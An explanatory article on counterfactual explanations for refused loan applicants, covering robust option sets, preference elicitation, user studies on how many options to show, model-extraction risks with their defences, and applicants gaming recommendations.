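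d(x₂, c₁) ≤ d(x₂, x₁) + D₁ < ε/2 + D₂ + ε/2 = D₂ + ε

The two loan applicants are 0.02 units apart, so any tolerance above 0.04 gives each of them both routes. The guarantee is weaker for options that aren't the closest. If an option's distance is δ below the limit, it stays in the set for everyone less than δ/2 away, so an option exactly at the limit can drop out after even a tiny change in the data.

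Returning the full set is impractical. Even with a tolerance of 0.05, it would include every income from $42,000 to $42,500 for the applicant told to earn more. With continuous features the set is infinite, and with discrete ones it can grow exponentially with the number of features. Leofante and Potyka therefore approximate it as follows:

1. Take the records in the training data that the model accepts, and sort them by distance from the person.
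2. Keep the nearest ones. In their experiments, they kept 50 or 1,000, depending on the dataset.
3. Go through these in order, keeping a record only if its direction from the person differs enough from the directions of those already kept.
4. Move each remaining record back along the straight line toward the person, stopping just before the model would refuse it.

The experiments used neural networks on five datasets, with at most five options in each set. For each person, they compared a set generated from the actual data with one generated from slightly altered data and measured the distance between the two. The table shows results for three of the datasets, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes.

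| Data | Distance between sets, their method | Distance between sets, DiCE | Distance from person, their method | Distance from person, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1.83 |
| Spam emails | 0.50 | 4.20 | 1.12 | 7.26 |
| Online news | 0.88 | 1.73 | 2.70 | 3.59 |

Leofante and Potyka's sets changed less than DiCE's, were closer to the original input and took at most 0.3 seconds to produce, compared with over a minute for DiCE. The options within each set were much further apart for DiCE on the spam data, but further apart for Leofante and Potyka on the news data. DiCE starts its search from random points, so its sets might differ even for identical inputs. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from sensitivity to the data.

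This kind of robustness covers changes in the person's data while the model stays fixed, so it doesn't make advice last longer after retraining. If the bank raises the tree's limits to $43,000 and five years, the two applicants still have the same pair of recommendations, but the new tree rejects both. Step 4 also removes most of any margin the accepted records had. When Leofante and Potyka left this step out, the distance between sets on the diabetes data hardly changed, at 0.22, but the options' average distance from the person rose to 1.38. A lender that wants both kinds of robustness could stop step 4 when the margin falls to the required level.

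### Recommending a range instead of a point

Several exact targets are each still vulnerable to small errors. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) instead recommends offering a region in which the model accepts every point. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it would approve the loan at any salary between $50,000 and $54,200.

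Their method places a box of a chosen size around the recommended data and looks for the closest position at which the model accepts the whole box:

1. Find the closest point that the model accepts.
2. Search the box around it for the deviation that leads furthest into the refused region.
3. Add that deviation to a list, and find the closest point that remains acceptable under every deviation on the list.
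4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds no deviation that leads to a refusal.

For the bank's linear model, a box that extends 0.2 units in each direction needs a centre with a score of 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.32. If only income is to rise, the centre is at $49,000 and the box covers these ranges:

- an income of $47,000 to $51,000
- card debt of $5,600 to $6,400
- 0.8 to 1.2 years in the job

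Any combination within these ranges is enough, so the applicant can change one feature without recalculating the others. The lowest income in the range is $2,000 higher than in the closest counterfactual, but in return the applicant can owe $400 more than now or have slightly less time in the job.

The upper limits need an explanation. Someone who reads "$47,000 to $51,000" might turn down a salary of $55,000, although the linear model would also approve an applicant with that income. If higher incomes also pass, the bank should write "at least $47,000".

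For decision trees, tree ensembles and a common type of neural network, the search is guaranteed to find the closest such region, within a small tolerance. It changes only numerical features, not categorical ones, so it could never produce the option of adding a guarantor.

A region also doesn't replace a set of different actions. The applicant on the public pay scale can't reach any income in the box above. They need a box around a different combination of changes, so a lender may have to offer several regions. A region doesn't guard against retraining either. If every weight in the loan model moves against the applicant by 0.05, the score at the centre of the box falls to −0.125. Maragno and colleagues use a simple linear model to show that this can happen however large the region and however small the change in the weights. If the current model ignores a feature but the new one gives it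 a slightly negative weight, someone with a large enough value for that feature is refused everywhere in the box.

Günther and colleagues present ranges in an explanation card, a short text that accompanies a counterfactual and states when it holds. They build on earlier work on regional counterfactuals, including VanNostrand and colleagues' 2023 system, FACET. The card gives two boxes, one around the counterfactual and one around the applicant. Everyone in the first box gets the favourable decision, while everyone in the second gets the unfavourable one and could reverse it with the same change.

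One of their cards explains a decision tree trained on a corrected version of the German credit data. It advises a refused applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 German marks. The card adds the following:

- The advice holds as long as savings are above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans have no effect on the prediction.
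- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could lead to another refusal.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

Someone opening a savings account might easily open a checking account at the same time, so whether the advice works could depend on the warning about the checking account. The counterfactual alone would not have included that warning.

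With a decision tree, the provider can read both boxes from the tests on the path to a leaf. In the loan tree, the box around the counterfactual covers incomes of at least $42,000, debts of at most $5,000 and any length of time in the job. To find the box around the applicant, the provider shifts this box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that lies in the applicant's leaf. The advice to earn $12,000 more and repay $1,000 therefore also works for people who earn between $30,000 and $42,000, owe at most $6,000 and have been in their job less than four years. A random forest or neural network has no single leaf that defines such a box, so the provider would need a search like Maragno and colleagues'.

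Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable only if it is strictly inside a box of accepted points. An exact closest counterfactual on the boundary is never stable, because the model rejects the points just behind it on the line back to the applicant. There is also no box around the applicant in which the same change works for everyone, since someone slightly further from the boundary would fall short. They prove that a counterfactual with neither box is uninformative, meaning that it doesn't restrict how a continuous model might treat other people. Even a tiny box satisfies their theorem, so a card has to state the box's limits for the reader to judge whether it is large enough to be useful.

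### Options that share their first steps

A set is more useful if the applicant can switch options after starting. Suppose they repay $2,400, which raises their score from −1.2 to −0.6. They can then qualify with another $2,400 repayment, a $7,500 raise or a two-year wait. If the bank then lowers the income weight to 0.75, those options become a $3,000 repayment, a $10,000 raise or a wait of two and a half years, but the first repayment still counts. But someone who waits two years and then moves to a new employer loses the points for all three years in the old job.

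Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, compare options by the paths that lead to them. They prefer paths that keep several good outcomes within reach and delay the point at which the person has to commit to one. Their measure, opportunity potential, is the share of the path to one option that also brings the person closer to another. For straight paths a and b, written as lists of changes, it is

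(a · b) / (a · a)

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The applicant's three single changes score 0 with each other, since a raise doesn't reduce the debt or add time in the job. If path a combines a $7,500 raise with a $2,400 repayment, its opportunity potential is 0.56 with respect to the $15,000 raise and 1 with respect to the $4,800 repayment.

For paths with several steps, Sokol and colleagues extend FACE, the method that moves through the records of real people. Their version, FACELIFT, selects whichever of the five or ten closest options has the highest opportunity potential. They tested it on 257 people from the German credit data whom a neural network had classified as bad risks.

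| Method | Opportunity potential | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| FACELIFT, choosing from 10 | 0.65 | 2.54 |
| FACELIFT, choosing from 5 | 0.61 | 2.40 |
| GrowingSphere, a search in a widening radius | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Prototype, a search near typical accepted records | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| FACE | 0.31 | 2.16 |

FACELIFT selects options by opportunity potential, the same measure used to evaluate it in the table, so its higher score is unsurprising. But its paths were more than twice as long as Prototype's. The experiment didn't simulate people meeting an obstacle and switching to another option, so it doesn't show how many more people would get their loan.

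Options that share a first step may be worth the extra distance if the applicant can choose between their endings later. Suppose three options share a first step that succeeds with probability 0.8, and each has a different ending that works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each option then has a 40% chance of success, as in the example at the start. If the applicant learns which endings work after completing the first step, and can still choose among them, the chance of success rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 70%. If the three paths were separate and the applicant had no time to start again, it would be 40%.

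Separate paths are better if applicants know from the start what they can do, because they have a 78% chance of including an attainable option. Options that share a first step also all fail if that step is impossible. An applicant who has no money to repay debt cannot use any of three plans that begin with a $2,400 repayment, so the bank should include at least one option that begins differently.

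## How many options to show and what people do with them

A bank can calculate which options would help an applicant, but the applicant decides what to do with them. Applicants may pick an option that doesn't suit them, give up on a long list, or assume that nothing outside the list would work. Researchers have rarely checked whether this happens. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, only 21% of which had been tested with users. Their three experiments measured both what people did with the advice and whether they liked it.

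### Advice that clashes with a timetable

Participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get a paid internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. Applications were accepted or rejected using a logistic regression, and every student needed at least three more stars to be accepted. The participant chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. The student had to succeed on reapplying and finish the courses quickly, because they could lose their home if there was a delay. A successful plan earned the participant five cents if it took two semesters and one cent if it took three.

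The model's inputs included the stars but not the timetable, which represented everything about an applicant's life that a lender can't see. In some tasks, the student could finish the recommended courses in two semesters, but in others they took three, even though a different plan would have succeeded in two.

The main alternative to counterfactuals was reason codes. These are a short ranked list of the features that counted most against an applicant, with no target values. Credit scorers already use versions of them. Upadhyay and colleagues listed the three skills with the largest weights in the model. For our loan applicant, the list would be income, card debt and time in the job.

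Each experiment compared reason codes with one other format, and every participant used both. The analysis covered 100 people in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. The table gives the results, with those for reason codes in brackets.

| Format compared with reason codes | Successful reapplications | Semesters when the advice fits | Semesters when one of two options fits | Semesters when the advice clashes |
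|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.00 (2.08) | Not tested | 2.90 (2.47) |
| Bar chart of the skills' weights | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.09 (2.06) | Not tested | 2.62 (2.52) |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.00 (2.01) | 2.13 (2.34) | 2.95 (2.36) |

One counterfactual led to about as many successes as reason codes did. It made people slightly faster when it fitted the timetable and much slower when it clashed. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means about nine in ten took three, compared with about half with reason codes.

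Participants' comments help explain the difference. Most who saw a counterfactual copied its course recommendations closely. Those who saw reason codes usually started with the most important skill, but many switched to the second most important when courses in the first came too late.

The second experiment tested whether more detailed reason codes would work better. Adding a bar chart of how much each skill counted didn't raise the success rate significantly, and plans took slightly longer when the timetable clashed. Some participants put more courses into the skill with the longest bar, even when this meant waiting for the third semester.

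The success rate was almost 16 percentage points higher with two counterfactuals than with reason codes, and it was higher under all three kinds of timetable. When only one option fitted the timetable, participants generally found it and finished sooner. When neither fitted, nearly all successful plans took three semesters. Some participants felt they had to follow one of the two options, even though a faster plan existed.

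The applicant on the public pay scale could make the same mistake. Suppose the bank suggests a $15,000 raise, a $4,800 repayment or a four-year wait. The applicant can't do any of these, but would qualify by repaying $3,600 and waiting one year. If they treat the list as complete, they will give up. Reason codes would at least direct them to card debt and time in the job, but the applicant might then repay only $3,000 and be refused.

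### Success or speed?

Upadhyay and colleagues give the most weight to the number of semesters in the condition where the advice clashes, because they think this condition is closest to real life. On that measure, reason codes did best in all three experiments. But the averages include only successful plans, so they don't reflect the higher failure rate with reason codes in the third experiment.

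If the overall success rates of 88.1% for two counterfactuals and 72.3% for reason codes also hold when the advice clashes, a rough estimate is that about 4% of all attempts with two counterfactuals succeeded within two semesters and another 84% in the third. For reason codes, the figures are 46% and 26%. Two counterfactuals are therefore the better format even when the advice clashes, if a third-semester success is worth more than about 73% of an earlier one. The participants' bonus valued it at only 20%, which favours reason codes.

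A lender can apply the same reasoning. Someone facing eviction needs the fastest route, while someone saving for a new kitchen may care more about being accepted at the first attempt. These goals don't conflict if one of the two options fits. By the same calculation, about 77% of attempts with two counterfactuals succeeded within two semesters in those cases, compared with 48% for reason codes.

The experiments don't directly show that two counterfactuals are better than one. The success rate was 78.5% with one and 88.1% with two, but these figures come from different experiments with different participants and timetables. The researchers also chose the second option to create the conditions they wanted to test, so the results show what happens when a second option fits, but not how often a search for diverse options would find one.

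The setting was also artificial in that participants advised imaginary students, using a simple model with four skills. Reason codes may have worked well partly because a list of three left out only one skill. The home-equity credit data have 23 features, so three reason codes would leave out 20, and in a nonlinear model the importance of a feature can depend on the others. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that real life would add more unknown circumstances, so the failure of counterfactuals in a simple task is still a warning. The result is convincing evidence that counterfactuals can fail, but it doesn't show that reason codes would do better for a real lender.

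Participants' preferences didn't match their results. About three quarters preferred the counterfactuals to reason codes, whether they had seen one counterfactual or two, and a similar share preferred the bar chart. They liked having exact numbers and found it easier to choose courses. A lender that chose the format customers preferred would have rejected reason codes every time, including where they led to faster plans.

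### Do more options overwhelm people?

Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, compared showing people several counterfactuals with showing them one. Participants who saw several scored higher on a test of understanding and were more satisfied. The researchers had worried that several examples might confuse people who knew little about machine learning or the subject of the decision, so they designed an interface with features for comparing the examples. The result supports showing several options, but the test didn't measure whether people chose a plan they could carry out.

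There is some indirect evidence that longer explanations take more effort. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, describes an experiment in which 600 people worked with explanations made up of rules. Adding rules or introducing new features slowed them down much more than repeating features they had already seen, though slower reading doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. If this also applies to counterfactuals, three options that involve income, debt and time in the job should be easier to read than three that each change four unfamiliar features.

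People can also disagree about whether more choice is an advantage. In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024), 12 students tried two interfaces for a fictional loan application. One guided them through questions about a single plan, while the other let them explore one or more plans and change any of the available features. Several students were excited to have more plans. Another said that exploring "took too much time and confused me", and one who was pleased to get many plans disliked the long list of features. No difference between the interfaces' ratings was statistically significant, as one would expect with so few people.

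These studies don't establish how many options are too many. Upadhyay and colleagues tested two options, and none of the other studies compared, for example, three with six. Limiting the list to two or three options is therefore a cautious choice.

### Asking about difficulty and limits

The bank can ask the applicant what would suit them instead of making the list longer. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface for this. It works with generalised additive models, which add up a separate function for each feature and, in this version, for some pairs of features. The bank's linear model is a simple model of this kind.

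GAM Coach first shows five plans based on default settings. The person can then answer three kinds of question:

- How difficult would it be to change this feature?
- What range of values would be acceptable?
- How many features may a plan change at most?

The answers go straight into an integer program. The program multiplies a feature's distance by 0.1 if the person finds the feature very easy to change, 0.5 if easy, 1 if neutral, 2 if hard and 10 if very hard. It removes any feature they mark as impossible to change and any values outside the ranges they accept. It then generates five new plans.

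For our applicant, the raise has a distance of 1.5, the repayment 2.4 and the wait 4. If they mark income as hard to change, the distance of the raise doubles to 3, and the repayment becomes the closest option. But if they mark everything as very hard, all three distances increase tenfold and the raise is the closest again. An applicant whose salary can't change should therefore mark income as impossible rather than hard, and the interface needs to make this difference clear.

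Wang and colleagues tested GAM Coach with 41 people who pretended their loan applications had been refused and looked for at least one satisfactory plan. Eight chose from the first five plans, and the other 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings. The median participant went through three rounds, or about 15 plans. Participants took an average of 8 minutes and 38 seconds to find a satisfactory plan.

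This is encouraging, but the study had no control group. Later plans reflected participants' answers, but by then participants had also seen more plans. Some would probably have found one they liked even if GAM Coach had generated new plans without using their answers. Comparing personalised rounds with the same number of unpersonalised rounds would separate the two effects.

The participants' settings are a better reason to ask people how hard each feature is to change. In the settings behind the chosen plans, participants rated the loan amount "very easy" to change six times and "impossible" nine times. An average difficulty score would have been wrong for both groups. Participants also favoured plans that changed few features (2.11 on average) and that they felt able to control. Some chose a plan because it would help them in other ways, such as reducing how much of their credit limit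 they used.

People needed practice to express their preferences. Of those who set a difficulty level, 28% immediately changed it, usually to a more extreme one, and 88% of those who set an acceptable range immediately changed the range. Participants rated the tool 5.02 out of 7 for ease of use, but some said it was hard to learn at first. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may have less patience than a paid study participant.

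### Learning from the options people choose

People may find it easier to say which of two plans they prefer than to rate how hard every feature is to change. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* presents PEAR, a method that asks people to choose from two to four plans at a time. PEAR starts with a probability distribution over possible cost functions and updates it after each choice.

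PEAR allows for mistakes by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the plan with the lowest cost to them. The probability that someone chooses plan i from a set is

exp(−λ × costᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−λ × costⱼ)

where the sum covers all plans j in the set. The larger λ is, the more reliably the person chooses the easiest plan. After each answer, PEAR multiplies the probability of each cost function by the probability that someone with those costs would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

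The applicant is equally likely to be any of the three kinds in the earlier cost table. The bank asks whether they would rather repay $4,800 or wait four years.

| Applicant | Cost of repaying | Cost of waiting | Probability of choosing to repay, with λ = 1 | Probability of this kind after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can negotiate pay | 3 | 6 | 95.3% | 49.8% |
| Fixed salary, some savings | 2 | 5 | 95.3% | 49.8% |
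| Fixed salary, no savings | 9 | 4 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

If the applicant chooses to repay, the bank can practically rule out the third kind. It can then tell the first two apart by asking whether the applicant would prefer a $15,000 raise to the repayment.

PEAR chooses each set of plans to minimise the expected cost of the plan the person is likely to pick. If people always pick the easiest plan, this is the same as minimising the expected minimum cost, which is how *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* chooses a set to display. A set that is good to display is therefore also good for learning a person's preferences from the plan they pick.

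In this example, asking questions has no advantage over listing all three options. If everyone answers accurately, each applicant gets their easiest option after at most two questions, just as they would with the list. Questions become useful when there are hundreds of combinations of raises, repayments and waiting times, because each answer helps the bank decide which combinations to generate next.

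The experiments used simulated people with randomly generated preferences. The researchers measured the extra effort a plan required on a scale from 0, for the person's ideal plan, to 1, for a plan based on average preferences. After ten questions, the extra effort was between 0.09 and 0.40 on the census data and between 0.15 and 0.45 on the dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It was lowest with sets of four plans and accurate answers, and highest with sets of two and answers that included mistakes.

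On the census data, with noisy answers, PEAR's plans had an average cost of 147, compared with 286 for the non-personalised method it extends. CSCF, another non-personalised method, averaged 154, but it found a successful plan for only 78% of people, compared with practically everyone for PEAR. CSCF's average may therefore leave out the more difficult cases.

Real people may answer less consistently than the simulated ones, whose mistakes followed the formula that PEAR assumes. Someone who answers ten questions may have to read up to 40 plans, four at a time, though in practice they can stop as soon as they are satisfied with one. The researchers acknowledge that larger sets require more mental effort, but they didn't measure it.

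*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* also uses a series of questions, but it tracks which cost functions are still possible instead of assigning each one a probability. It then searches for a recommendation that takes all of them into account. This is useful if the bank has no good estimate of how common different preferences are.

Both methods can show someone an impossible plan before they can rule it out. Budde and colleagues warn that long interactions may tire people and raise privacy concerns. The researchers suggest starting with a few simple questions, such as which changes are impossible, and asking for feedback on plans afterwards. This order makes sense because one answer, such as "my salary can't change", can remove more unsuitable plans than several comparisons.

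### Should the letter name a target or an action?

In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people to act as loan officers and rank three types of explanation they could give a customer in 15 lending scenarios. The explanations gave a target ("Your income needs to be above $42,000"), suggested a general kind of action ("reduce your total debt") or named a specific action ("pay off your car loan"). Participants ranked the specific action first in about 50% of cases, the general action in 26% and the target alone in 24%.

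Specific actions were the most popular, but participants preferred something else about half the time. Their choices depended on the scenario, their own preferences, social factors and whether the action seemed feasible. Participants were choosing advice for somebody else, and six of the 15 scenarios involved approved loans, so the percentages don't measure what refused applicants want to read.

The counselling experiments suggest that naming only one specific action is risky, because people tend to follow precise advice even when it doesn't suit them. A letter can reduce this risk by giving the target first and the action as an example: "Reduce your card debt to $1,200 or less, for example by making a monthly payment of $400 for a year." An applicant with savings can then see that a single payment would also work. None of these studies tested this combination, so a lender should test it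 before relying on it.

Unfamiliar terms need an explanation beside them. GAM Coach's participants checked the meanings of features a median of 25 times, and one still didn't understand "credit utilization" after reading the definition. Seven of the 41 participants reported plans that made no sense to them, such as getting a loan by asking for $13 more. Such a plan may be valid, but a bank should investigate the model before sending the plan.

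*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) showed participants a simple layout, with the original data beside the counterfactual in a table, the changed features highlighted, and a short description. A table like this also lets an applicant check the data the bank used. The assessment tool by Singh and colleagues covers this in one of its seven statements, which is about whether the information helps people find and correct misunderstandings about their situation. Other statements are about whether the information is easy to understand, explains the reasons for the decision and is socially appropriate.

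### Choosing the number, order and wording

The following procedure combines these findings with the earlier checks on validity and attainability. Where evidence is lacking, it uses the more cautious choice.

1. Before generating options, ask which changes are impossible and when the applicant needs the decision. Offer "I'd rather not say" as an answer, and don't ask for reasons.
2. Search within these answers, including combinations of changes. If only one plan remains, as for the applicant on the pay scale, send it alone. Adding impossible options would only make the letter longer.
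3. If several options remain, start with the one that has the lowest expected cost across the plausible kinds of applicant. Add another only if it would be clearly easier for some of them.
4. Stop at two or three, also because each extra option reveals more about the model. If some applicants would still have nothing they can use, invite them to request another plan and say what they can't change.
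5. Put the options in an order that the applicant can understand, and state it. If they have a deadline, start with the fastest. Otherwise, start with the one they said was easiest. Without any answers, vary the order randomly between applicants, as Upadhyay and colleagues did with their two counterfactuals, so that no option always benefits from coming first.
6. For each option, give the target, an example of how to reach it, the time it takes and what must stay the same. Say how likely the option is to fail if the model changes, or until what date the bank will honour it. GAM Coach can produce a signed record of a plan for this purpose.
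7. Say that other combinations may work and explain how to check one. A short list of the most important features could help people whose circumstances don't fit any of the options, but this mixture of counterfactuals and reason codes also needs testing.

For an applicant who hasn't answered any questions, the central part of the letter could read as follows:

> You could qualify in either of these ways, though there are others.
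>
> - You repay your card in full ($6,000), and your income stays at $30,000 or more.
> - Your income rises to at least $50,000, and your card debt stays at $6,000 or less.
>
> Both options require you to stay with your present employer. If neither is possible, you can tell us what you can't change and we will look for another plan. A smaller repayment combined with more time in your job may also be enough.

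Both options have a margin under the current model. The applicant on the pay scale learns from the last sentence that a combination might work, so they have a reason to ask.

The bank should then test the letter by randomly giving applicants one, two or three options and recording how many reapply, how many succeed and how long they take. It also needs to count those who never reapply, because a success rate among reapplicants would omit people the letter discouraged. It would need about 220 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 78% and 88% at the usual 5% significance level. The test should include people for whom none of the listed options is possible, because the counselling experiments found the greatest delays among them.

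## What extra options reveal about the model and what the law requires

Limiting a letter to two or three options protects applicants from overload, but it also serves the bank's interests. Each extra option reveals more about the model, which could help a competitor copy it. Applicants might also follow advice that raises their score without making them more likely to repay. Both risks depend more on how the bank chooses the options and who can request them than on how many a letter contains.

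### Three options can reveal a linear model

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant about all three single changes, each of which just reaches the threshold. The applicant knows their own data and can write g for the number of points they lack:

- 1.5 × income weight = g
- −2.4 × debt weight = g
- 4 × job weight = g

The weights are therefore g/1.5, −g/2.4 and g/4. Setting g to 1.2 gives the bank's own weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and the constant is −2.4 because the applicant's present score must be −1.2. Any other positive g rescales the whole formula without changing any decision, so the applicant can now predict the bank's decision on anyone.

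Two options would leave one weight unknown, but only until the applicant compared letters with someone else. In general, p boundary points are enough to determine a linear model with p features, as long as each point adds new information. With 23 features, that takes 23 letters with one option each, or eight letters with three. A lender that refuses thousands of people a year therefore does little to keep its model secret by offering one option instead of three.

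How much counterfactuals reveal can depend more on the distance measure than on the number of options. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact closest counterfactual reveals a linear model's whole boundary if the distance measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is. With straight-line distance, the applicant's closest counterfactual changes income, debt and time in the job in proportion to their weights, so a single option reveals all the weights. With the sum of absolute changes, an attacker who can choose the inputs normally needs p + 1 counterfactuals. These results assume exact answers and continuous features that can take any value, so letters that give real applicants rounded figures reveal less.

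A margin of unknown size also makes the model harder to copy accurately. Suppose the bank recommends a $20,000 raise, a $6,000 repayment or a six-year wait. Someone who mistakes these for boundary points will calculate weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. Their copy of the model would refuse the applicant at an income of $45,000, although the bank would approve. But if all the options had the same margin, the ratios between the weights would be correct and only the constant would be wrong. Otto and colleagues also show that an attacker can still recover a linear model from counterfactuals with a known safety radius by making some extra queries.

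### How well copies match the original

For more complicated models, researchers usually train a copy on the counterfactuals and measure how often its decisions agree with the original's. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs did this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), using neural networks trained on data about census incomes, criminal defendants and credit-card customers. With 250 queries and one counterfactual per query, the copies agreed with the originals in about 90% to 98% of cases. On the census data, a copy trained on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals agreed in only 81% of cases.

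The results support the bank's concern about extra options. When each query returned three, five or seven counterfactuals, agreement rose further. However, an attacker also needs to know what real applicants look like. Without that knowledge, agreement on the census data was about 84% after 250 queries.

Counterfactuals for refused applicants are enough to copy a model this way. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, copies trained on 400 queries, with counterfactuals only for the refusals, agreed with the original model on 94% to 99% of test records. Adding a margin to the recommendations hardly reduced agreement. On the home-equity credit data, after 200 queries, it was 95% with ROAR's robust recommendations and 96% with the closest counterfactuals. Recommendations generated with an autoencoder lowered it to 82%, but such methods tend to require bigger changes from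 applicants.

A copy of a model can agree closely with the original on typical records but miss parts of a decision tree that few test records reach, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They also warn that some attacks succeed partly because of better search methods or additional data. Researchers need to run the same attack without explanations to measure how much they contribute.

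Counterfactuals can also reveal whose records were used to train the model. One attack that Oksuz and colleagues review uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to guess whether that record was in the training data. In one setting on the home-equity data, the attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't. In several other settings, it did little better than chance. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such attacks can succeed with only a set of counterfactuals and no access to the model.

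### Defences that cost applicants little

The cheapest defences limit who can request options or remove details that applicants don't need.

| Defence | What it protects | Cost to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sum of absolute changes instead of straight-line distance | The weights of a linear model | Usually none, and fewer features change |
| Give options only to identified people with real applications | The model, against mass requests | Little |
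| Never send a real borrower's complete record as a counterfactual | Past borrowers' privacy | Little |
| Round targets to a figure beyond the boundary | The exact position of the boundary | A slightly larger change |
| Add random noise under a formal privacy guarantee | The model or past borrowers, depending on the design | Less precise or more demanding advice |

The third defence matters for methods such as FACE, which select real people's records as targets. The bank can still use one of these records to find an option, then send only the features to change, with their values rounded.

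Of the defences in the table, noise most reduces the usefulness of the advice. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which noise cut copying almost to the level possible without counterfactuals, while the advice kept some of its usefulness. Limits on requests affect the advice less but are easier to evade. Aïvodji and colleagues note that a few hundred queries can look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Using several accounts is harder at a bank that checks identities than on an open website.

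Genuine applicants can still share their letters, but sharing isn't always harmful. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* suggests that people could use shared information to estimate their chances before applying, since applying for a credit card can lower their credit score.

The risk of revealing information about the model is therefore a good reason to limit how many options anonymous users can generate, but a weak reason to withhold a second option from a refused applicant who can't use the first.

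### Raising the score without improving the outcome

Suppose the applicant moves their $6,000 card balance to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau. The bank's model now gives them a score of 0.3 and approves the loan, but they owe as much as before.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes between acceptance, which is a favourable prediction, and improvement, which is a favourable change in the outcome the model is trying to predict. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to admit only visitors with a low risk of Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may hide the symptoms and get in, but is just as likely to be infected, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

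Their method looks for the lowest-cost action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying the loan, x is the person's current data, and do(a) means the person carries out action a. The designer or user chooses the required probability γ. The search considers only features that help cause the outcome, whereas the ordinary counterfactual search requires only that the model accept the altered data.

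If a lender guarantees approval for a change that doesn't improve the applicant's creditworthiness, it makes what König and colleagues call a "binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, the applicant may make the change and still be rejected because the lender has updated its model.

The advice can cause that update. Suppose 100 past borrowers had no card debt and 90 of them repaid. The bank then advises refused applicants to clear their cards, and 100 applicants do so by moving the debt elsewhere. If only 60 of these new borrowers repay, the repayment rate for people without card debt falls from 90% to 75% (150 out of 200). A retrained model that requires 80% will refuse everyone without card debt, including applicants who really paid it off.

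*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect. Its example is a company that screens applicants for programming jobs by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Applicants gain skills by earning a master's degree, so the degree should remain a useful signal when more of them have one. But software can generate daily GitHub activity, and if many applicants use it, a later model may give that activity no weight. A larger margin then wouldn't help an applicant who had been told to increase it.

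They prove that recommendations can become invalid in this way if they change features that are effects of the outcome rather than causes, or if such features influence which action a person is given. In their experiments, standard counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed after retraining, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid under a wide range of conditions. Avasarala and Gupta (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, using a model of how people respond to advice, and give the example of people opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit scores.

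These methods depend on knowing what causes the outcome, and a lender may not know whether staying longer in a job makes people more likely to repay or is only a sign that they are. They also do little to help an applicant who would already repay but whom the model misjudges, because that person needs a way to contest the decision.

The risk that people will game the options is a reason to choose them carefully rather than to show fewer. A single option that invites people to hide debt does more damage than three that would make them better able to repay. Wording can also help, since "Pay off $4,800 of your card debt without borrowing elsewhere" is harder to game than "reduce your reported card balance to $1,200".

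### What a lender can hide by choosing the options

A lender that shows only one option also decides what the applicant doesn't see. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare this power to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. A single decision may have thousands of counterfactuals, and a company can search them for one that suits its interests.

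In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old mainly because of their age. The closest counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. The bank could instead say that they would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Both statements are true, but the second hides the main reason and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. A lender can also steer people by choosing which counterfactuals to show. If our bank sold debt-consolidation loans, it could show the repayment option and leave out the raise.

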